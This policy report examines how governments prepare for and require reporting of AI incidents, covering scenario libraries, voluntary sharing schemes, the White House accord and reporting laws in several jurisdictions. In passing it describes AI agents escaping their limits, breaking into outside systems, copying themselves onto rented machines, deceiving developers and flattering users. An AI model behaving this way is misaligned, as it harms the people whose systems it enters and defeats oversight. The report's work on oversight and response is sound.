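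The study has three steps. The team first built a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber attack. To avoid collecting only the scenarios they already worried about, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each class and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. The cyber questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. One of the eight combinations (unintended, widely available, no approval) roughly matches the payments emergency. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The method is a response to American planning, where 12 of the 15 official scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the list of abilities that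 the government then built.

Next they listed 65 abilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed model". The pilot covered 13 of these. For each scenario, the raters asked whether the ability would be of any use, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how much it would help and how much collateral damage it would cause, each on a scale of one to three.

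The last step applies a decision rule, and the team tried several. Under the "no regret" rule, an ability's score is the share of scenarios in which it is relevant, helps at least partly and does not cause severe side effects. Other rules count only abilities that change the outcome, or only those with no substitute. A government can switch rules without redoing the ratings, which helps when ministers disagree about how much risk to accept.

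Mobilising the relevant institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive abilities, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, or about one scenario in the library.

The comparison between classes bears more directly on whether to adapt existing plans. In 62% of the pairings of an ability with a loss-of-control scenario, a government would need the ability and could not improvise it. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyber, because existing institutions can do part of the work in those two classes. Some loss-of-control scenarios also needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. The two test cases fit this pattern. Health and police systems could handle much of the weapon case, while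 the escaped agent needs preparation that nobody has done. The team also found that scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did, so identifying the class correctly may not be enough to choose the right response.

The same four people wrote and rated the scenarios, so a shared hunch that loss of control is uniquely hard would affect both the scenarios and the ratings. They assumed a generally competent government and did not look at any real one. To check whether the scenarios were far-fetched, they compared them with five possible versions of 2030 that the British government had published. Every scenario fitted at least two of these, though the scenarios as a set suited a world of very fast AI progress better than a slow one. The order of the classes seems more believable than the size of the gaps between them.

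The team advises governments to start with two steps that require few resources. A government should assign a lead institution, and where possible a specific office, to each class of crisis. It should also check what standing relationships it has with AI developers, the firms that use their models, suppliers and allied regulators. The evidence for standing networks is mostly historical. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, governments built their response networks during the emergency. The study takes this point from a report by the London think tank Chatham House (2026), which argues that lasting international arrangements seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster. Three cases don't establish a general rule, and networks that worked quietly would be harder to find in the record. But the cases do suggest that a government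 that does nothing in advance will probably have to build its network during a crisis.

### Why nobody prepares enough

Mengesha, the lead author of that study, used the earlier paper on the "coordination gap" to try to explain the neglect. Everyone benefits if society can absorb an AI failure, but the company that slows a release or pays for standby capacity bears the cost alone. Companies also gain from vagueness, because a published trigger limits their options in negotiations with regulators and rivals. Uncertainty makes the neglect worse. In experiments where groups had to pool money to avoid a climate disaster, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point was, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

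Other fields have found partial remedies. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so responders don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. Mengesha thinks the AI field can borrow these tools, but warns that AI harms cross categories more easily and may leave less time to respond, and that the field hasn't had decades to build trust.

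Mengesha proposed a registry of response plans to supply the missing incentive. Companies that filed good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or an advantage in government contracts, and might forfeit a bond if a declared trigger occurred and they failed to act. Mengesha warns that firms might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, officials might mistake filing for readiness, and companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. These risks apply equally to an AI crisis plan and to an AI annex in a cyber plan.

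### How many countries have a plan

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compared 24 countries, including Australia, China, the United States, Britain and South Korea, using public evidence up to the end of August. It found that around 40% of them, or about ten, had fairly stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents. To qualify, a country needed an emergency plan or procedure that covered AI, a record of using it in an exercise or a real incident, and either coordination between agencies or evidence of learning from incidents.

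That figure excludes countries that have a plan but haven't practised it, so the number with a plan is probably higher. The paper gives no separate total for plans, and a lack of evidence, according to the paper, does not prove that a country has no plan. The paper also does not distinguish dedicated AI plans from cyber procedures with a section on AI, so the figure doesn't show which approach is more common. Nor does the figure contradict The Strategist's claim in February that China alone had a national-level plan for an AI crisis, since a lower-level procedure was enough for a country to be counted.

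Two-thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, while 40% had them for responding to those risks. Only seven had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, the area in which the response to the invented emergency had problems with Dublin.

### What a combined plan would contain

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Grundy and Sadler would keep the existing framework and the National Coordination Mechanism, and their plan is a way to get the right people into that mechanism's meetings. The Australian government accepted that it still had to work out how AI harms fit in. Chatham House favours adding AI-specific modules to what exists. It suggests, for instance, that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover shocks caused by AI. The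 main remaining dispute is whether AI should have its own entry on the list, with its own minister.

A reasonable compromise is to give loss of control its own line and handle the rest through existing plans. The minister responsible for the visible harm would still lead, and would bring in the AI Safety Institute as soon as anyone suspected an AI system. A separate named lead would handle an escaped agent that has not yet hurt anyone. One candidate is the dedicated regulator that Australia's government plans, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), though companies may hesitate to call an office that can also penalise them. Whoever leads, the plan should settle who declares the emergency and who speaks to the public while false messages are spreading. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the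 Effective Altruism Forum, treats both questions as institutional as well as technical problems.

The contact list would hold names and night-time numbers for people at developers, cloud providers and foreign institutes, and somebody would ring them every few months to check that they answer. The agreed decisions would cover which measures each person may order, and who checks what else depends on a service before it is shut off. They should also cover when Australia calls other governments. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria anywhere for that step.

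Exercises would come last, and they could also settle whether to adapt existing plans or write one for AI. American agencies and AI companies held a tabletop exercise in 2024, and Grundy and Sadler want AI scenarios in NEMA's national programme. A more useful exercise would give the same emergency to two teams that have not seen it before. One would work from today's plans with a short AI annex and a contact list, and the other from a dedicated AI plan. The organisers would not tell either team at the start that AI was involved. Observers would record how long each team took to suspect an AI system, to reach someone at the developer who could act, and to agree on who was in charge.

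If the annex team kept up on all three, a separate plan would add little. If it found the developer quickly but then lost two hours while ministers disputed the lead, Grundy and Sadler would have a strong case for a separate line on the list. If both teams spent most of the night looking for a hacker, the problem would be how responders first diagnose an event, and every plan would need better first questions. The exercise should include at least a weapon case and an escaped-agent case, because averaging the results could hide an important difference between them.

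## The case for voluntary partnership

Even when a government has the right contacts at a company, its crisis plan depends on how much the company is willing to share and whether it would report a problem without being asked. Supporters of voluntary partnership think that companies share information sooner and more fully with officials who cannot punish them. They also think that short legal deadlines produce poor reports, and that a duty to report does nothing to improve a government's ability to respond. Australia's National Coordination Mechanism works on this basis, and so did most American policy on AI incidents until October 2026, when the officials in charge started talking about compulsion.

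### Why a partner might hear more than a regulator

The Frontier Model Forum made the fullest case for voluntary partnership in a May 2026 issue brief. It argued that information sharing depends on trust, and that companies soon stop sharing anything useful if they expect it to lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a rival.

Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that one of its AI agents spent the weekend guessing passwords at a university. Nobody knows yet whether it got in. If the only official the company can ring has the power to fine it, its lawyers will want the facts first, and that may take a week. If ringing commits the company to nothing, an engineer can do it that morning and ask whether anyone else has seen the same thing. The earlier call helps the university much more, even though the caller knows very little.

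The argument is stronger for near-misses. A legal duty to report needs a trigger, usually some defined harm, and an agent that tried to get past a security barrier and gave up has harmed nobody. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit such events better. It also warns governments that companies would share less if taking part in a sharing scheme could itself trigger a duty to report. Aviation offers some support for voluntary reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for honest errors they report promptly. But airlines also have a legal duty to notify accident investigators immediately after a crash. The confidential scheme has always operated alongside that duty, so its success is not evidence that aviation could do without it.

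Part of the objection to short deadlines is about what the forms ask. If a report has to state the cause within a day or two, it will often contain a guess. OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about why its April 2025 update flattered users, even though it had the model and all the records. The engineers who could write a good report are also likely to be the ones trying to stop the agent. According to the Forum, definitions matter as much as deadlines. If the definition of an incident is too broad, serious reports get lost among trivial ones, and if it is vague, companies interpret it differently and officials cannot compare what they receive. These are good reasons to write a reporting rule carefully, but none is a reason not to ask for a short early notice first.

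The third claim is that partnership builds the government's own skills, because officials learn how models fail by working with the people who build them. In the United States they have mostly done that by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the NIST centre test their models before release, as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out that it has far fewer staff and computers than the companies, and thought the agreements could help to fill the gap. An official who has spent a month testing a model alongside its developer will probably know whom to call when it fails. This benefit shows only that a reporting duty is not enough by itself, since a government could have both the duty and the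 testing agreements.

### The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement

The Forum's own scheme is the most developed attempt to put this view into practice. The Forum started in July 2023. Its staff later spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers working out what the companies could tell each other, and in March 2025 every member signed a voluntary agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Lawyers were involved because the members compete with each other and needed a way to discuss safety without giving away trade secrets or breaking competition law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage.

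The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories, and everything the companies share has to fall into one of them. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its rules. "Threats" are attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and details of who is behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

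The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The issue brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak from a rival may test its own model against it and strengthen its defences. One of the nine uses concerns incident response, but it covers only writing response plans in advance. There is no separate category for information about incidents, though an account of an escaped agent might count as information about a model's ability to act on its own. The agreement helps companies prepare for an emergency, but it was not designed for urgent communication during one.

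By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. It has not given figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the six companies share information daily or a few times a year.

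The best documented use of the Forum came in April 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were using it to detect customers, especially in China, who collect a model's answers in bulk to train a cheaper imitation. American officials estimate that this technique, called distillation, costs the companies billions of dollars a year. So rivals do warn each other without being legally required to. But all three were losing money to the same people, and each gained from what the others knew. A developer would have much less to gain from reporting that its own agent had broken into a hospital.

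Governments are not yet part of the arrangement, so an official who wants information held by the members has to ask one of them. The Forum intends to try the arrangement with other AI companies first and to set up channels to governments "as needed". It told the NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

### Exercises, a playbook and a missing centre

The government had tried to build its own partnership. In June 2024 CISA, the US cyber security agency, ran a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from federal agencies and technology companies talked through a cyber attack involving an AI system. CISA held another exercise later that year and turned the lessons into the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025.

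The playbook has a checklist of what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one. It explains how CISA will analyse the information, mark it to control who else may see it, and pass warnings on to others. It also describes the legal protections that cover what companies share. Following it is voluntary. Its main limitation for AI emergencies is that it is written for cases where the AI system is the victim. It would have been little use to the invoicing firm in the invented payments emergency, where nobody had attacked the firm's agents. A partnership also needs government staff to respond to companies, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

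The July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a more permanent body, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security was to set up with the NIST centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Forum links developers with each other, whereas the AI-ISAC would pass warnings about AI security threats to the owners of essential services, such as power companies and banks.

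It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC has opened. The closest equivalent is a coordination group that the White House announced in July 2026, under an executive order from June. AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share the software flaws that advanced AI systems find, so that several teams don't waste time on the same one, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The group includes developers of open-source models, who have no ISAC of their own. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not say which developers were included. The report did not mention the AI-ISAC. The group's task is also narrower than the AI-ISAC's, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software. AI agents that exploit those flaws on their own are a different problem, which became urgent that summer.

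### The White House accord

After several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement in response, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from hacking anything by accident. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

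The accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can hire its own auditor to apply its own test. The four layers also do not include telling the government about an incident, so a company can report bad news to its own board and no one else. The signatories did accept that governments might one day write these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

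The companies also had a large part in writing the terms. Stan's *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord, and ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support. People who favour partnership could reasonably see this as an advantage, because companies know which controls they can run. The companies' role may also be why the accord includes no duty to tell anybody outside.

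Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Google was the only one of the three largest cloud providers to do so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Forum's sharing agreement, but Nvidia and xAI do not, so only four companies are in both schemes. Neither scheme assigns any tasks to the owners of data centre buildings.

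### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering.

The task force's tone was less relaxed than the accord's. In the week of 12 October, after Anthropic's test agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the four leaders warned companies that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The warning did not specify a penalty or define "delayed", so a company that wanted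 to comply would have had to guess whether it had a day or a month to notify the government.

On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of that date, by 12 February 2027. Michael is responsible for building the reporting system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Cairncross lead a separate group on the accord. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

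The charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Two days after the meeting, Clayton used the visa incident to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reported. In the same interview, Clayton asked for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies that would not hold them back. The two aims may be compatible, but companies deciding how candid to be in November will know that a legal duty could follow in the spring.

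Democrats in Congress had a different criticism. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

### Where the October practices send a report

Clayton's task force has not yet produced its reporting system, so the most detailed federal advice for now is the ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. The last three concern reporting, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the steps.

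A company whose agent has escaped its limits should first contact everyone whose systems the agent broke into or exploited, including those it only passed through. It should give their security teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. It should also share lessons with other firms in the supply chain, such as the testing company that ran the agent or the provider that rented out the computers. This is one of the few parts of the American schemes that deals with data centre operators, and it treats them as recipients of information. A developer that followed the advice would at least have to talk to its victims, which partly answers the complaint in TechRadar.

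The company next notifies the government, first making any reports the law already requires, including to CISA and the police. It then reports voluntarily to the NIST centre and its counterpart at the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised computers would not help another developer prevent the same thing. Finally, the company tells the public when and where the law requires it.

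This is sensible advice, and companies had a say in it through a NIST consortium whose members commented on the practices before publication, according to ExecutiveGov. But it has two weaknesses in an emergency. The report officials would need to tell a runaway agent from a thief is optional and comes last. Companies also decide for themselves how serious an event is, because NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common approach to scoring for future work. Two developers could have the same near-miss, and one might report it while the other recorded it as routine testing.

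A company could also end up reporting one event to CISA, the police, the NIST centre, the NSA and possibly Michael's system. This is only a nuisance if those offices share reports, but otherwise each may assume that another is handling the event.

### The record of voluntary schemes

The federal government has run a large voluntary scheme before. Under a 2015 law, the Department of Homeland Security set up Automated Indicator Sharing, in which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the internet address that malicious software reports to. Companies that joined received protection from lawsuits over what they shared, so the programme had much of what supporters of partnership ask for.

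In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed Automated Indicator Sharing, a programme run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for exchanging information about cyber threats. The number of indicators shared had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, and participation had dropped to its lowest level since 2017. The auditors blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. They also found that an important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns about its connection to the programme.

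The fall is awkward for the voluntary case, but it does not show that thousands of companies stopped sharing out of fear, as critics suggest. Much of it may reflect the loss of one or a few very large contributors. An earlier audit had also found that the indicators often came without enough context to act on, which gave companies little reason to stay. A voluntary scheme probably declines if nobody maintains it, because companies can stop contributing without breaking a rule, and the government may not notice for some time how little it is receiving.

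Companies' own promises to notify governments are also narrower than they sound. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 committed it to notifying a US government body if one of its models needed stronger protections than the company's standard set. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that the company would "aim to" share information with government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and posed a serious risk that the company had not contained. Both promises depend on how capable a model is, so neither covers harm done by an agent of modest ability. Anthropic's also would not have required it to notify the Australian or Irish government. The 2026 accord did not close these gaps, although it could have.

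### What supporters can reply

The Forum's arrangement addresses some of the problems with Automated Indicator Sharing. It has six members instead of hundreds, and it covers a few defined risks, partly because the Forum thinks that vague schemes give people too much information they cannot use. If one member stopped contributing, the other five would soon notice. The arrangement is reasonable for sharing warnings among developers, but it is less convincing for national emergencies, when the government has to hear from companies outside the Forum, including small ones like the invoicing firm.

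Supporters can also argue that legal requirements take a long time to put into effect. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule to implement it was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, so most private companies still report to CISA only if they choose to. In the same week, CISA improved its voluntary form without seeking outside approval. The October practices were published about five months after NIST's workshop. But the 2022 law has been slow partly because industry objected to its scope and cost, so companies cannot fairly cite the delay as evidence that legal duties do not work.

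Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. A National Law Review contributor expects the October practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and expects their definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored them might then be held liable even if Congress passed no new law. But this pressure usually comes after someone has suffered a loss. The contributor also advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their incident investigations so that the findings are privileged. This is sound advice for a client, but it may leave the government with less information about incidents.

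Clayton expects oversight of AI to grow out of dialogue, and has cited the way the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve deal with risk in finance. Bank supervisors spend most of their time talking with banks, and they often learn of problems early and informally. But they can also demand a bank's records, fine it and restrict its business, and banks know this when they talk to them. If finance is the model, the partnership depends on powers that officials rarely need to use. Supporters of a purely voluntary approach would have to show that AI companies will be as forthcoming with officials who lack such powers.

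The task force could test that before February. The NIST and NSA centres have invited voluntary reports since 16 October, and they could publish how many they have received, how long after discovery each arrived, and how many came only after a victim or a journalist had found out. If most came within a day or two and included near-misses that nobody else knew about, a legal duty would add little. If the centres have received only a handful, or mostly late ones, the case for a legal duty would be stronger, because the companies will have had four months of the conditions they asked for.

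## The case for legal duties to report and cooperate

Supporters of legal duties doubt that many companies will report incidents voluntarily, because a company that does so faces legal fees, bad publicity and worried customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. A report warns the next potential victim and lets rival developers fix the same fault in private. Mengesha explained the neglect of crisis planning in much the same way. Supporters therefore argue that reporting must be compulsory and that the duty must apply equally to every company.

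Suppose two developers' agents break into outside systems in the same week. One developer tells the government, and its hospital customers soon ask whether they should switch. The other keeps quiet and picks up some of those customers. The first developer will hesitate to report next time. If both had to report, neither would lose customers to the other by being honest. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, perhaps partly because it would also bind their competitors.

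A law would also cover developers that have never joined the Frontier Model Forum or signed the White House accord. It would help employees who want to give a warning, because they could tell the company's lawyers that the law requires it.

The argument depends on enforcement, because a company that reports is no better off than before if one that stays silent is unlikely to be caught. Victims will reveal some incidents, but a near-miss may be known only inside the company, so California's law protects employees who report dangers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028.

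### What the laws require

The table compares four laws. The New York and California laws apply to frontier developers, the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models, and the US federal law applies to operators of critical infrastructure.

| Law and start date | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
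| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to a suitable authority, such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | The public cannot obtain reports under the state's records law |
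| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No bar on using a report in enforcement |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice; duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cyber security breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials must protect trade secrets |
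| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in 2022; duty awaits a final rule | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | No set fine for lateness; CISA can issue a subpoena and the government can go to court | Regulators cannot punish a company on the basis of its report alone |

The code of practice is voluntary, but it is the main way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Its reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm, so a company has to classify an incident before it knows how long it has to report it.

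The reporting triggers in California and New York are narrow. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An AI agent that breaks into a government website and injures nobody would usually fall outside the law, unless it had also deceived its developer. The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable.

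The invented payments emergency would also have fallen outside the AI reporting rules. Nobody died, and the nine-hour disruption was serious but not "irreversible", which the European rule also requires. The invoicing firm that ran the agents was not a frontier developer. If the emergency happened in the United States after the 2022 law's rule takes effect, the payments network would probably have to report it, but would have 72 hours to do so.

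Australia's critical infrastructure law sets a shorter deadline. Operators must report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, but even that is longer than the whole emergency lasted. Deadlines of days mostly help regulators learn from an incident afterwards. Of the laws in the table, only California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life looks designed for an emergency, and it would not have applied here.

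The laws also leave a gap around data centre operators. Suppose a cloud provider notices a customer's agent renting hundreds of extra machines and copying itself onto them. The provider may be the only company that can see the spread, but none of the four laws would normally oblige it to tell anyone, because it did not develop the model and nobody has broken into its own systems.

### A 24-hour regime built on developers' own claims

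The most detailed academic proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), would require deciding before a model is released what counts as an incident. Ortega based the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

First, before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. The main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the model cannot help a technically able person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as an experiment in which novices who used the model did no better than those who did not.

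After release, any event that weakened one of the developer's claims about its model would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that the model could not help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then found it guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed. Ortega contrasts this with a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. A response team with no expert on water systems might struggle to apply that test to an attack on a treatment plant, but would find it easier to check the event against a list of written claims.

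The developer would have 24 hours from discovering the incident to notify a government agency, through a telephone line staffed day and night or a short form. On the form, the developer would describe what had happened so far, the effects and its response. If the danger was ongoing, the agency would coordinate containment with other agencies and companies.

Once the danger had passed, the agency could investigate the cause. It would have a legal right to the developer's documents and logs, and to extensive access to the model, including some access to its internal workings. It could then require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to change their safety procedures.

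Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A developer finds that someone has used its model to write convincing fraudulent emails to grid staff. This counts as an incident because the developer's national security case had claimed that the model's safeguards would withstand jailbreaks. The developer blocks the attacker's access and, six hours after the discovery, calls the agency to pass on what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet happened and gives the attacker's details to the police. It starts its investigation 20 days after the report and finds a new jailbreak that got past the developer's filter. It then requires every developer to add this type of fraud to its national security case and to test new models against prompts based on the incident.

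The precedents partly answer the Frontier Model Forum's view that near-misses should be reported through voluntary channels. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant had to report that a backup barrier against radiation leaks had been out of action for eight hours, though nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. American laboratories must report within 24 hours when an organism covered by the genetic engineering rules escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. A legal duty can therefore cover events that harmed no one, provided the industry has a definite standard for judging them. Nuclear plants have a list of safety systems, and Ortega's national security case is an attempt to give AI developers an equivalent.

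The equivalent is weaker because the developer writes it. Ortega acknowledges that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But people find new jailbreaks all the time, and each one arguably weakens a broad claim that the safeguards are robust. Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened. Without a threshold, the agency could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the one about the grid.

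The proposal also excludes models that people download and models that the public cannot use. Several of the 2026 incidents, including the Medicare breach, involved experimental models in internal training or tests. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use as well, and this now seems essential.

### Australia's plan

Australia is closer than most countries to combining a reporting duty with crisis planning, but very little of its plan is law yet. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review after OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September 2026, required officials to advise on AI companies' reporting duties and on "cooperation arrangements during incidents". PM&C published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, and the government accepted all of them.

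Several of the review's recommendations bear on coordination. Recommendation 3, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near-misses, for example by limiting how officials can use what developers disclose. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans must consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans and report by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). This is the nearest the government has come to the AI crisis plan that Grundy and Sadler proposed, although it requires only changes to existing plans.

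Two other recommendations in that account could help in an emergency: that the AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs for research and testing, and that the government encourage frontier developers to establish research and safety work in Australia. A developer with safety staff in Sydney would be much easier to reach on a Thursday evening than one whose offices are all in California.

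On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". They would also have to publish safety frameworks and respond to new standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

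The government has not published a draft bill. Piper Alderman points out that it has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a notifiable incident or what counts as reporting "rapidly". The bill should reach parliament in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. Some press reports made the plan sound more settled. For example, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said companies would have to report "immediately", which is stricter than the government's "rapidly".

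Australian companies' existing reporting duties concern cyber attacks. Operators of critical infrastructure must report under the 12-hour rule, and businesses above a certain size must report ransomware payments within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* described the draft of the detailed ransomware rules in early 2025, and the rules took effect that May. Both duties normally fall on the victim. A developer whose agent harms someone else still has no specific duty to report the harm as an AI incident.

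The possible "failure to prevent" offence is the least certain part. The review recommended that officials consider options for criminal law reform, including making a company criminally liable if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. This kind of offence suits AI because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has so far agreed only to consider the offence, although HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported it as if the government had already agreed to create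 it.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that the heads of AI companies should face criminal liability because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Walsh has a point about American fines. California's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum of 3% is far more likely to influence a board's decision.

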